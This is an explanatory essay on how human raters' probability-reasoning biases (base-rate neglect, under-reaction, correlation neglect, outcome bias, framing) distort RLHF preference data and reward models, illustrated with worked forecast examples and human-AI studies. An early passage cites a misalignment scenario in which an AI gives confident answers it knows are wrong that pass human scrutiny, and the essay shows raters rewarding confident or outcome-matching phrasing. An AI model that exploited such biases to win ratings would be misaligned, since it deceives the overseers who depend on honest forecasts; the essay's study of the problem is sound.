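# How Human Raters Misjudge Probabilistic AI Answers: Belief-Revision Biases in Preference Data

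## What raters are asked to judge, and what correct belief revision looks like

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of their answers. A rater, someone a developer pays or asks to grade or compare answers, reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Developers use many of these picks to train a reward model, a second model that scores any answer, and then train the AI to write answers that score well. When the answers contain forecasts, percentages or hedged claims (those worded with doubt, such as "probably" or "I'm not sure, but"), the pick depends partly on how the rater handles probability. Psychologists have been documenting since the 1960s that people depart from the mathematics of probability in consistent ways, though researchers still dispute what those departures are and how many of them are mistakes.

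A rater might have to compare two AI answers to the question "Will the city council approve the new tram line this year?" In answer A, the AI puts the chance at about 70%, while in answer B it says the council will almost certainly approve the line. Both answers give the same reason, a committee's endorsement in March. "Almost certainly" has no fixed value in ordinary English, but *ICD 203*, a directive that standardises the language of US intelligence reports, puts it at the top of a seven-step scale, and 95% is a fair reading. The rater has to choose between the two answers before the council has voted.

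The choice also matters for safety. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates misalignment with a system that gives confident answers it knows are wrong, and these answers stand up to human scrutiny. A rater who leans towards confident wording provides only weak scrutiny of such answers.

### From choices to a reward model

Preference data are records of which of two answers a rater chose. Each record includes the question and both answers, but usually not the reason for the choice. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reproduce a record from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. Someone had asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", who had left office in 2018. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa "as of my last update" and advised checking a current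 source. The rater preferred the second answer, which was correct, hedged and longer, but we can't tell from the record which of these qualities the rater was rewarding.

Most reward models turn such records into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(c[r(A) − r(B)]), where logistic(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the score, or reward, of an answer, and c is the rationality parameter, which measures how reliably the rater picks the better answer. With c = 1, the rater picks the better of two answers one point apart in reward 73% of the time. With c = 3 the figure is 95%, and with c = 0 the rater chooses at random. Adding ten points to every reward doesn't change these probabilities, because only the gap enters the formula. Comparisons can therefore reveal differences in reward but not its absolute level, as Liu and colleagues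 note.

Training adjusts the rewards until the formula's predicted win probabilities match the win rates in the data, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes. Suppose 65 of 100 raters pick B, the "almost certainly" answer, over A. With c = 1, B's fitted reward exceeds A's by ln(65/35), or about 0.62. This gap is the same whether B really is the better answer or the raters merely prefer certainty.

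So the formula makes strong assumptions about raters, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists: preferences are transitive, a single number captures them, only the difference between two rewards matters, and who the rater is makes no difference. Real raters break these assumptions. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that people can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A because they notice a different quality in each pair, and that raters disagree with each other. If half the raters value candour and half value decisiveness, they split 50–50 on the tram answers and the fitted reward gap is zero, even though no rater was indifferent, and pairwise choices alone cannot identify the two groups.

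For belief revision, the most damaging assumption is implicit in c. Developers usually fix c at one value for everyone, which treats departures from the true reward as uniform random noise, as Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*. Random errors average out as the data grow, but a bias towards "almost certainly" is consistent, so more data only measure it more precisely. It becomes part of r before any optimisation against the reward model begins. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point less formally, describing preference labels as judgments made under instructions and time pressure, in which a rater may reward confidence in a wrong answer.

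### What makes a forecast good

Whether the lean is a fault depends on which answer raters should have preferred. One standard is calibration, which means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so events a forecaster calls 70% likely happen 70% of the time. Calibration can only be measured over many forecasts, but the rater sees only one. It is also too easy to achieve. Where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) raises this problem for AI forecasters and recommends reporting calibration together with other scores.

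The commonest of those is the Brier score, after the US Weather Bureau's Glenn Brier. For a yes-or-no question it is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. (Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, summed over both outcomes, so the original scale ran from 0 to 2.) For the tram line, reading "almost certainly" as 95%:

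| | Council approves | Council refuses | Average if the true chance is 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A, 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| Answer B, 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.2725 |

A is the better forecast on average, but B scores better whenever the council approves, which happens seven times in ten. Anyone who grades the pair on a single outcome will therefore usually prefer B.

A wins on average for a general reason. If the true chance is q, a stated probability of p has an expected Brier score of q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term comes from the event's uncertainty, which the forecaster can't change, and the second is zero only when p = q. The Brier score is therefore a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is best when forecasters state their true belief. Brier wrote that a forecaster who gives only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but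 himself". Another proper scoring rule is the log score, the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, which penalizes confident misses much more heavily than the Brier score does.

Counting right and wrong calls does not have this property. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an event with a true chance of 60% and two forecasters, one who says 60% and one who says 100%. Both predict yes, so both are right 60% of the time, but their expected Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.40.

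The identity also implies that a rater who wants the lower expected score should pick the answer whose stated probability is closer to the rater's own belief. The midpoint between 70% and 95% is 82.5%, so the rater should pick A if their belief is below 82.5% and B if it is above. Instructions may ask for something else, such as helpfulness or clarity. But to the extent that the rater is judging the forecast, the right choice depends on the belief they bring to the comparison.

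### Revising a belief, correctly and otherwise

Bayes' rule fixes how evidence should move that belief. It is simplest in odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Posterior odds equal prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

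log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

Suppose one tram proposal in five wins approval within the year, so the rater starts at 20%, or odds of 0.25. The rater then learns that the committee endorsed the proposal. Endorsements are six times as common among proposals that pass as among those that fail, so the odds become 0.25 × 6 = 1.5, a probability of 60%. In natural logs, −1.39 + 1.79 = 0.41, allowing for rounding. The signal strength, S, is the absolute value of the log likelihood ratio, here 1.79. A rater at 60% should choose answer A.

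People do not reliably land on 60%. To describe where they land instead, the economist David Grether in 1980 put a weight on each term:

log posterior odds = a·log prior odds + b·log likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule is the case a = b = 1. *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024) sets out the readings of the other cases. When b is below 1 the person under-reacts to the evidence, and when b is above 1 the person over-reacts. When a is below 1 there is base-rate neglect, too little weight on how common something was before the new evidence arrived, and when a is above 1 the prior gets too much weight. With the tram numbers:

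| a (prior) | b (evidence) | Bias | Posterior | Nearer answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | none | 60% | A |
| 1 | 0.5 | under-reaction | 38% | A |
| 1 | 2 | over-reaction | 90% | B |
| 0 | 1 | complete base-rate neglect | 86% | B |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | base-rate neglect and under-reaction | 55% | A |

Two of the biases flip the rater's choice, so the data passed to the reward model favour the overconfident answer. Under-reaction doesn't change the choice. A rater whose estimate is 38% and one whose estimate is 60% both pick A, so this pair of answers cannot show the difference between them. Preference raters don't report probabilities, as participants in belief-revision experiments do, so much of the information about their beliefs is lost.

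The complete case, a = 0, means mistaking the likelihood ratio for the posterior odds, which is how *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) defines base-rate neglect. In its example, even when a medical test has a likelihood ratio of 19, a patient who tests positive is more likely healthy than ill if fewer than one person in twenty has the condition.

Benjamin (2018), in *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases*, a long review of this literature, warns against treating base-rate neglect and under-reaction as opposites, because a and b are separate weights and one person can have both below 1. The rater in the last row of the table does, and reaches 55%, which looks nearly correct. Ignoring the prior makes people move too far when the evidence contradicts it and too little when the evidence agrees with it. For example, if the rater starts at 80% instead of 20%, with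 the same endorsement, Bayes' rule gives 96% while complete neglect gives 86%.

A single response is therefore poor evidence of any particular bias. The 38% in the table could equally come from a rater who reads the endorsement correctly and gives the prior a weight of about 1.65. *Two base rates, two weights* (Shavit, 2026) raises this ambiguity about conservatism, the older name for under-reaction, since too little movement could mean that people overweight the prior or underweight the evidence. Experimenters can separate the two by choosing values that remove one of the weights. If the prior is 50%, its log-odds are zero, so a drops out and any error must come from b. If the likelihood ratio is 1, b drops out instead. Grether's rule also assumes that b is the same for weak and strong evidence. Models in which perceived strength follows a power of true strength do not make this assumption.

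Neither weight covers what happens when a rater sees the same evidence twice. Both tram answers cite the same endorsement. A rater who updates on it after reading A and again after reading B multiplies the odds by 6 twice, which brings them to 9 to 1, or 90%. This mistake is called correlation neglect, which means treating overlapping evidence as independent. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) gives Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the paper to check it. The mistake is harder to notice with an AI adviser because it takes the form of agreement. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who treats an AI's agreement with her as independent corroboration, although she and the AI share evidence.

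In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) work out how someone should combine her own evidence with an AI's when the two overlap. If both are equally informative and share half their evidence, each log likelihood ratio should get a weight of two thirds. As the overlap becomes complete, the weights fall to one half, so the evidence counts only once. For two sources with a likelihood ratio of 6 each, the correct belief is 73% with half the evidence shared and 60% with all of it shared, while the rater who ignores the overlap reaches 90%. The model also has a separate multiplier for trust, which scales the AI's evidence up or down regardless of overlap. Distrust can cancel double-counting, so a person may reach a sound belief through two errors. The theory concerns people who take AI advice on yes-or-no questions. Paid raters comparing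 two answers face a similar problem, but the same weights may not apply to them.

### Three beliefs a rater may revise

The discussion so far has covered only the rater's belief about whether the claim is true. While reading the answer, the rater may also revise their belief about how reliable the AI is, and once the outcome is known, they may revise their belief about how good the forecast was. Bayes' rule applies to all three beliefs, but the evidence differs, and behaviour that is an error for one can be reasonable for another.

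An AI's answer can change both a rater's belief in the claim and the rater's trust in the AI. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, describe a person who is unsure whether a source is as reliable as claimed, and whose trust shifts towards whichever account of the source makes the message less surprising. Suppose a rater puts the tram claim at 20% and knows nothing of the committee. The AI writes "almost certainly". If it is careful, it uses that phrase for 60% of true claims and 10% of false ones, a likelihood ratio of 6. If it is careless, it uses the phrase for half of all claims, true or false. The rater thinks the AI is equally likely to be careful or careless. Given the rater's 20% prior, a careful AI would write "almost certainly" 20% of the time and a careless one 50% of the time, so the rater's trust that the AI is careful should fall from 50% to 29%.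 Belief in the claim should rise from 20% to only 31%. An observer who assumed the AI was careful would expect 60% and conclude that the rater had under-reacted, even though the rater followed Bayes' rule exactly.

Diagnosing a rater's error requires knowing how reliable the rater thinks the AI is. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) observe in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* that when this reliability is unknown, no single posterior is correct without further assumptions. Raters can still misjudge reliability in a recognisable way. Shavit describes a less familiar base rate that people may neglect, the frequency of the cue itself. An AI that writes "almost certainly" in nine answers out of ten will be confident and right on many occasions, which are easy to count. But those occasions are no evidence that the phrase indicates a true claim if it appears just as often with false ones.

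Raters can revise their belief about a forecast in light of the outcome only after the event, so a rater who compares answers to an open question never does this. Suppose the council does approve the line, and the rater had thought A's 70% and B's 95% equally likely to be the true chance. Approval is 1.36 times as probable under B's figure, which should raise the rater's belief in that figure only from 50% to 58%. A refusal would have been six times as probable under A's figure and should have raised belief in it to 86%. Outcome bias is judging a forecast or decision by how things turned out instead of by what was known when it was made, and a rater who has it would call B the better forecast because of the one approval. Hindsight bias, which Benjamin defines as overestimating afterwards how much oneself and others knew beforehand, affects memory. A rater who put the chance at 60% in March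 recalls in December that approval was never much in doubt, and A's 70% starts to seem too low.

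## The view that raters move too little

The oldest claim about how people handle evidence is that they under-react to it. The support comes from studies of laboratory games with known odds, radiologists using AI, and online participants working with an AI assistant. None of these studies had people grade answers for a reward model, so applying the results to preference raters is an inference.

### Bags of poker chips

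In the 1960s the psychologists Lawrence Phillips and Ward Edwards tested people with bookbags full of poker chips. In Edwards's best-known example, one bag holds 700 red chips and 300 blue, and another holds 300 red and 700 blue. The experimenter picks a bag by tossing a coin, then draws twelve chips, returning each before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. People typically put the probability that this is the mostly red bag at 70% to 80%, but the correct answer is 97%.

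Each red chip multiplies the odds by 7/3 and each blue chip divides them by 7/3, so four surplus reds give a likelihood ratio of about 30. The coin toss sets the prior at 50%, so any error must come from b, Grether's weight on the evidence. An answer of 70% implies b = 0.25, and an answer of 80% implies b = 0.41. Edwards wrote that people need between two and five observations to move as far as one should move them.

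Many similar experiments followed. Benjamin reviewed them and found that under-reaction was the main error in this kind of task, although weak evidence can lead people to over-react. The result is hard to dismiss because the experimenter states the prior and the make-up of the bags, so there is a single correct answer.

Edwards considered three explanations. People may misjudge how much a single chip tells them, they may judge each chip well but combine the chips badly, or they may avoid writing down extreme numbers. Which explanation is right matters for preference data, because a rater who picks one of two answers never writes down a number. A reluctance to write "97%" might not affect the pick, but misjudging the evidence or combining it badly still would.

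### Radiologists who see an AI's probabilities

Judging poker chips is very different from expert work. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test with professionals, in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. For each possible condition, a radiologist moved a slider to give the probability that it was present and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. Every radiologist saw the X-ray and, depending on the round, an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither.

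Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy as agreement with a panel of five experienced chest specialists. They counted a condition as present if the panel's average probability for it was above 50%.

The experiment had three designs, because radiologists differ greatly in skill and cost a lot to recruit. In the first, 159 radiologists read a different set of 15 patient cases under each of the four conditions. In the second, 33 radiologists at a Vietnamese hospital group read the same 60 cases four times, at least two weeks apart so that they would forget their earlier readings. In the third, 35 radiologists read 50 cases without the AI and then again with it. Only the last two designs show how a radiologist's belief about a patient changes after seeing the AI's figure.

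The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, so most of them would have done better by copying it. Yet seeing its probabilities did not significantly improve their average accuracy, whereas seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%. The radiologists did use the AI's probabilities, moving their own about 18% closer to them. Their accuracy improved when the AI gave a condition a very low probability and got worse when it gave an intermediate one, and the two effects cancelled out.

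To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a version of Grether's rule with separate weights for the AI's evidence and the radiologist's own reading. The best-fitting version had weights of 0.26 for the AI and 0.88 for the radiologist. In the tram example, these weights would give a belief of 32% instead of the correct 60%.

Underweighting the AI can't by itself explain why AI help made some readings worse. Someone who moves in the right direction but not far enough will sometimes fail to change a wrong decision, but every change they do make will be for the better. On average, they gain from AI help, only less than they could. Agarwal and colleagues therefore needed to add a second error, in which radiologists treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own even though both came from the same X-ray.

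For example, suppose a condition affects one patient in ten and the AI says 30%. That is three times the base rate, so as fresh evidence it favours the condition with a likelihood ratio of nearly 4, although 30% sounds like "probably not". Suppose also that a radiologist has already settled on 20% after noticing a faint shadow that the AI saw too. If the AI has seen nothing more, the radiologist should stay at 20%. With the fitted weights, the radiologist moves to about 30%, counting the shadow twice, even though the AI's evidence gets only a quarter of its apparent weight. In the data, too, radiologists' probabilities rose on average when the AI's figure was between 20% and 60%, whereas correct updating would have lowered them.

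So the experiment supports this view only in part. Overlap alone justifies a weight below 1, but for equally informative sources the formula of Kong and colleagues never gives a weight below one half. The AI here was better than most of its users, so the estimated weight of 0.26 still looks too low. But the estimate depends on what the model assumes about overlap. It ranges from 0.25 to 0.53 across the three versions that Agarwal and colleagues fitted, which is well below 1 in every case.

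Lack of motivation doesn't seem to be the cause, because a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. Lack of information doesn't seem to be the cause either, because the radiologists had read about the AI's performance and seen fifty of its predictions, and only 16% thought it inaccurate. Some may still have misunderstood how it worked, which Agarwal and colleagues don't rule out. Results also varied a lot around the average, and 48% of the radiologists did improve with the AI.

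Preference raters run the same risk when their own knowledge, the AI's answer and anything they look up all come from the same few news reports.

### One assistant, several kinds of task

The radiologists were revising a belief about the patient, but raters also form a belief about how reliable the AI is, and there is evidence of under-reaction here too. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 American adults, recruited online, worked with one AI assistant on three tasks: spotting grammatical errors, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. Participants did the tasks in random order, with ten questions in each, for 7,200 trials in all. The assistant's answers were scripted to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. On each question, participants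 chose whether to answer it themselves or let the AI do it, saw the correct answer, and then estimated the chance that the AI would get the next one right.

Participants who held their first estimate more firmly should have moved less. To measure firmness, Biswas and colleagues asked participants before each task what they would believe if the AI's next answer were right and what they would believe if it were wrong. Someone who starts at 60% and says that a right answer would raise this to 64% and a wrong one would lower it to 54% is reasoning as if they had already seen nine answers. Bayes' rule then determines how far that person should move after each real answer, and the steps shrink as answers accumulate.

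Participants moved in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have, with a slope of 0.52 where 1 would be correct. In the example, a first wrong answer would on average take the person from 60% to about 57% instead of 54%. Looser rules for which hypothetical answers to accept gave slopes of 0.47 to 0.49. People answer hypothetical questions imprecisely, and this alone pulls the estimated slope below 1, so participants may have under-reacted less than the estimate suggests.

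Beliefs also carried over between tasks. For each ten-point increase in a participant's belief at the end of one task, their starting belief in the next was three to four points higher. The AI's actual accuracy on the earlier task had no separate effect once the statistical model included the participant's belief about it. Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as a mistake because, they argue, a rational user would start afresh with each task. That seems too strict, since the same system did all three tasks, and a system that is bad at grammar might well be bad at planning. The three accuracy levels were unrelated in this experiment, but participants could not have known that beforehand.

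Raters often grade many kinds of answer in one session, and these two results together suggest that the order will matter. Suppose one rater has just graded grammar corrections and thinks the AI is right 40% of the time, while another has just graded picture questions and thinks it is right 90% of the time. Both are about to grade forecasts. At the measured rate of carry-over, before reading any forecasts, the first rater's estimate of the AI's reliability will be 15 to 20 points lower than the second's.

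Experience would close this gap at half the proper rate, and perhaps not at all. Biswas and colleagues showed participants the correct answer after every question, but someone grading a forecast about an undecided council vote gets no such feedback. Low trust also harms comparisons, even though it applies to both answers equally, because a rater who distrusts the AI will learn less from the reasons in either answer and will be more inclined to choose whichever is closer to what they already thought.

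People also differ in how accurate they expect the AI to be before they see any answers. Participants who scored one point higher on a five-point scale of general trust in automation initially estimated the AI's accuracy to be about eight points higher.

### When the AI contradicts a firm belief

In all these estimates, under-reaction is a fixed discount, with people applying a half or a quarter of the evidence whatever they believed beforehand. Kovach and colleagues ran an experiment large enough to test that description, and the results contradict it. They showed each of 377 Americans 160 photographs of faces. For every face, participants gave the probability that the person was over 21, saw an AI message reading either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could then revise that probability. Excluding a few rounds that ran out of time, this produced 60,252 pairs of beliefs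 from before and after the message.

Participants changed nothing in 79% of the pairs, which hurt their accuracy. The AI was right on 76% of the faces, while their first guesses were right on 62%. Their revised guesses were right on only 66%, so they improved by less than a third as much as they would have by copying the AI.

How far people moved depended heavily on where they started. On average, those who already put the probability above 62% did not move after an "over 21" message, and neither did those below 31% after an "under 21" message. People who were almost certain of the opposite moved the most. The table compares average beliefs with the results of Bayes' rule, using the AI's actual hit rates and assuming that its message was independent of what the participant had seen. The 45% and 55% rows use the midpoints of ten-point bands, and the 70% row follows from the 62% threshold.

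| Belief before that the person is over 21 | AI's message | Bayes' rule | Average belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Over 21 | 7% | 32% |
| 45% | Over 21 | 69% | 53% |
| 70% | Over 21 | 87% | about 70% |
| 55% | Under 21 | 23% | 47% |
| 97.6% | Under 21 | 91% | 78% |

People moved too little in the three middle rows and, at least by this benchmark, much too far in the top and bottom rows. Some of the excess movement may have been sensible, since people who are right 62% of the time should not be 97.6% sure, and the AI's message may have reminded them of this.

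No fixed discount can produce this table. A discount multiplies the log likelihood ratio by a constant b, so it shifts the log-odds by the same amount wherever a person starts. The resulting shift in probability is largest near 50% and almost disappears near 0% and 100%, the reverse of what happened. Fitting the 45% row requires a b of about 0.3, and fitting the 2.5% row requires about 2.9.

Adding base-rate neglect doesn't make the rule fit the data. Weights of about 0.26 on the prior and 0.17 on the evidence reproduce both of those rows, but they also imply that someone at 70% who hears the AI agree should drop to 60%. People at 70% actually stayed there. Kovach and colleagues fitted a flexible, three-parameter version of Grether's rule, which captured 42% of the predictable variation in average beliefs.

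A rule with one parameter captured 91%. Under this rule, people read "more likely over 21" as a claim that the probability is at least 50%. Those who already agree keep their belief unchanged, and everyone else moves part of the way to 50%. The fitted fraction was 56% of the gap. So people seem to have checked the message against their own opinion and learned nothing from it if they already agreed. But Grether's rule fitted about a third of participants better than a more flexible form of the 50% rule did.

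Better information about the AI made little difference. Kovach and colleagues told half the participants nothing about its accuracy (the NOINFO group). They told the rest (the INFO group) that it was right about 76% of the time, and with every message they repeated its accuracy for people over 21 and for people under 21. The thresholds for not moving were 59% and 30% in the INFO group and 64% and 31% in the NOINFO group. Afterwards, the two groups gave nearly the same average estimate of the AI's accuracy, 68% and 67%.

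The pattern may not be specific to AI. Kovach and colleagues also examined data from an earlier experiment in which Vodrahalli and colleagues gave people identical advice labelled as coming from either a human or an AI. People updated in much the same way under both labels.

These results partly support the view that people move too little. Under-reaction was by far the more common error, and it was strongest when the AI agreed with the participant. But the AI's message was only a few words long and gave no reasons. An answer that explains its forecast might be harder to treat as mere agreement.

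### Five years in a hospital

Each of these experiments took a few sessions at most, whereas some raters do the work for months. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) is the closest thing to long-run evidence. It studied a hospital system that introduced an AI for detecting blood clots in the lungs. The records cover 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists, from before and after eight sites adopted the AI between 2019 and 2022. The AI either flagged a clot or did not, and the radiologist made the diagnosis.

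When the AI found no clot, radiologists disagreed only 2% to 3% of the time, and this hardly changed over the years. When it flagged a clot, they disagreed about 30% of the time at first. That rate fell to about 12% by the second year and stayed roughly there.

The early rejections look like the underweighting in the X-ray experiment, and their decline suggests that experience can correct it. But Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues point out that deference would produce the same decline. Radiologists who saw what happened to flagged patients may have learned that the flags were usually right. Or they may have stopped checking so carefully, or decided that overruling the AI was a legal risk if it turned out to be correct. Separating these explanations would require knowing which flags were right, because radiologists who were learning would have stopped rejecting only the correct flags, while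 those who were deferring would have stopped rejecting false ones too.

The hospital records can't settle this, because for most patients the radiologist's diagnosis is the final one. They also contain no probabilities, so it isn't clear that the original 30% was too high. Some details suggest that radiologists rejected flags for more than one reason. Among those most inclined to disagree, the rejection rate fell from about 65% to 30% by the second year, then rose to about 50% by the fifth. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that these radiologists may have deferred too much for a time and then begun to judge more independently. Agreement with the AI's flags was 91% among radiologists who inspected its highlighted image moderately often, compared with 81% both among those who rarely looked and among those who looked most. The rejection rate doesn't distinguish between flags rejected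 after study and flags rejected unseen.

The same ambiguity would affect preference data. If experienced raters come to accept an AI's surprising forecasts more often, a developer can't tell from their choices alone whether the raters have learned how good the forecasts are or have stopped judging them.

### What the view predicts for grading

If raters under-react to evidence, they are likely to mark down forecasts far from their own prior, even when the evidence supports those forecasts. This is an inference from the experiments above, in which no one had to choose between two forecasts.

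Under-reaction changes a rater's choice for some pairs of answers and not others. It made no difference between the tram answers of 70% and 95%, but suppose the rater compares 70% with a third answer of 30%, so that the midpoint is 50%. A rater who gives the committee's endorsement its full weight reaches 60% and picks the 70% answer. One who gives it half its weight reaches 38% and picks the 30% answer, so the preference data show a win for the forecast that made less use of the evidence.

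Under-reaction favours whatever the rater already believed, so it will reward confident forecasts on some questions and cautious ones on others. A rater who starts at 90% and then reads evidence against the claim with a likelihood ratio of 6 should drop to 60% by Bayes' rule, but a rater who gives that evidence half weight drops only to 79%. Choosing between answers of 55% and 90%, the rater who under-reacts picks 90% because it is closer to 79%.

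The face experiment suggests one exception. When a bare AI message contradicted participants who were nearly certain, they moved from 2.5% to 32% on average, although the message justified moving only to 7%. A rater who behaved like that would choose a surprising forecast of 50% over one of 5%, even though 5% is much closer to the justified figure.

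## The view that raters move too much, and on the wrong evidence

Psychologists who think people over-react usually mean that people give too much weight to vivid evidence, such as how things turned out, which side a forecaster named, or the latest test result, and too little to duller facts such as base rates. The evidence comes from students, online workers and Danish family doctors. Some of them graded another person's judgment, which is closer to a preference rater's job than guessing the contents of a bag of poker chips, but none graded AI answers for a reward model.

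In the classic 1973 demonstration of base-rate neglect, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave people short personality sketches and asked how likely each was to describe an engineer rather than a lawyer. They told one group that the sketches came from a pool of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and the other that the pool was 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. The two groups gave almost the same answers, although under Bayes' rule, if a sketch leads the second group to say 50%, the first group should say 84%.

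### Judging a decision by its result

Baron and Hershey (1988) named outcome bias in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*. In five studies, undergraduates read about medical decisions or gambles and learned how each had turned out. They rated the thinking behind a decision as better, and the decision maker as more competent, when the result was good. The participants understood that they had all the relevant information the decision maker had, so a good result was not evidence of better thinking. The first study had only 20 participants, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated it with 692 people and found the bias again.

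The good or bad consequences of those decisions might have affected the ratings, but a forecast can be right or wrong without such consequences. In *Belief bias and representation in assessing the Bayesian rationality of others*, Anderson, Leventhal and colleagues (2019) tested whether being right or wrong is enough on its own to affect ratings, using a task in which Bayes' rule determines which judgments are sound.

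In their first experiment, 98 psychology students each assessed 32 cases in which a fictitious physician diagnosed whether a pregnant woman was carrying one fetus or twins. The students saw how common each kind of pregnancy was (90% and 10%, or 95% and 5%), how accurate the physician's test was (70% or 75%), what the test showed, what the physician concluded, and what the woman was actually carrying. They then said whether the physician had drawn the most reasonable conclusion and how certain they were.

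Twins are so rare in these cases that "one fetus" is always the reasonable diagnosis. Even when the test indicates twins, the probability of twins is only between 11% and 25%. The actual number of fetuses doesn't affect whether the diagnosis was reasonable, because the physician could not have known it. The table shows the share of students who called the diagnosis reasonable, calculated from their average verdicts.

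| | Diagnosis proved right | Diagnosis proved wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with Bayes' rule | 67% | 54% |
| Broke Bayes' rule | 59% | 39% |

The students responded to sound reasoning, but they responded more to whether the diagnosis was true, which they should have ignored. Approval was about 17 percentage points higher when the diagnosis was true and about 12 points higher when it agreed with Bayes' rule. On the fuller scale that included certainty, Anderson and colleagues report a partial eta squared of .43 for truth and .24 for agreement with Bayes' rule. Partial eta squared is the share of the variation that one factor explains after setting aside what the other factors explain.

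Diagnoses that broke Bayes' rule but happened to be right also got more approval than sound diagnoses that proved wrong, 59% against 54%. The margins of error overlap, so the difference could be due to chance. Even equal approval would be a poor result, because in half of the unsound cases the physician diagnosed twins when the base rate and the test both pointed to one fetus, which no weighting of the evidence could justify.

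The second experiment, with 141 online workers, varied how the numbers appeared. One group saw percentages, and another saw counts, which make the reasoning easier to follow. Of 1,000 women, 950 carry one fetus, and the test wrongly reports twins for 285 of them. The other 50 carry twins, and the test correctly reports twins for 35 of them, so only 35 of the 320 reports of twins are true. A third group saw the counts drawn as a picture. The picture made people more sensitive to whether the diagnosis was sound, while counts alone did no better than percentages. Anderson and colleagues report no matching drop in the influence of the outcome, which was as strong overall as in the first experiment (.42). Only 75 of the 141 workers passed all four attention checks, but the picture's benefit was clearer among those who were paying attention.

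Unlike the participants in these experiments, a rater grading an AI's forecast doesn't know everything the AI took into account. The outcome is therefore some evidence about whether the AI judged well, though as in the tram example, a single outcome is weak evidence. Participants had no such reason to consider the outcome, and it still influenced them. Some people may let it influence them deliberately. Dietvorst and Simonsohn argue in *Intentionally "Biased"* that people often deliberately use information they are supposed to ignore, and that they can be persuaded not to.

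### Naming the winner

A probability forecast names an event and attaches a number to it. People who grade forecasts afterwards rely heavily on which event was named. Yeung (2014), in *Framing effect in evaluation of others' predictions*, told 112 Americans about a student's prediction for a football game between two universities. Half read that University B had a 30% chance of winning, and half read the equivalent forecast that University A had a 70% chance. B won, so the Brier score is 0.49 either way, but 21% of those who read the version naming B called the prediction wrong, compared with 52% of those who read the version naming A. Accuracy ratings differed in the same way, and did so again among students in Beijing.

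In a later experiment the forecast concerned a student vote on bus passes, and Yeung varied the result as well as the wording. Participants rated accuracy from 1 to 7:

| Forecast | Proposition passes | Proposition fails |
|---|---|---|
| "70% chance it will pass" | 5.97 | 2.64 |
| "30% chance it will fail" | 3.79 | 3.74 |
| Brier score of either | 0.09 | 0.49 |

The bottom wording got almost the same rating whether the proposition passed or failed, although its Brier score was more than five times worse when it failed. Neither wording has much of an advantage if the two results are weighted equally, but if the forecast is calibrated, the proposition passes 70% of the time. With that weighting, the ratings imply an average of about 5.0 for "70% chance it will pass" and 3.8 for "30% chance it will fail". Graders who know the outcome would therefore teach an AI to phrase its forecasts around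 the more likely event. This is harmless in itself, but they would be rewarding the phrasing rather than the forecast.

Yeung's fifth experiment comes closest to preference data, because participants had to choose between two sets of predictions. They played a manager comparing two analysts. One analyst had given a company an 80% chance of going public. The other had given it a 15% chance of not going public, or an 85% chance that it would. The company did not go public, so the first analyst was slightly less wrong, and the analysts' other predictions balanced out. Even so, 56 of the 85 participants chose the second analyst, who had stated the probability of the outcome that occurred.

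The order of presentation strongly affected which analyst people chose. When the analyst who had named the actual result came first, 35 people chose that analyst and 9 chose the other. When that analyst came second, the split was 21 to 20. People who were better with numbers were less likely to make the mistake, but understanding the logic was not enough to prevent it. In the final experiment, Yeung showed 115 people both wordings of one forecast, and about three quarters agreed that the wordings were logically the same. The gap in accuracy ratings shrank but did not close, and 58% of participants left their first rating unchanged.

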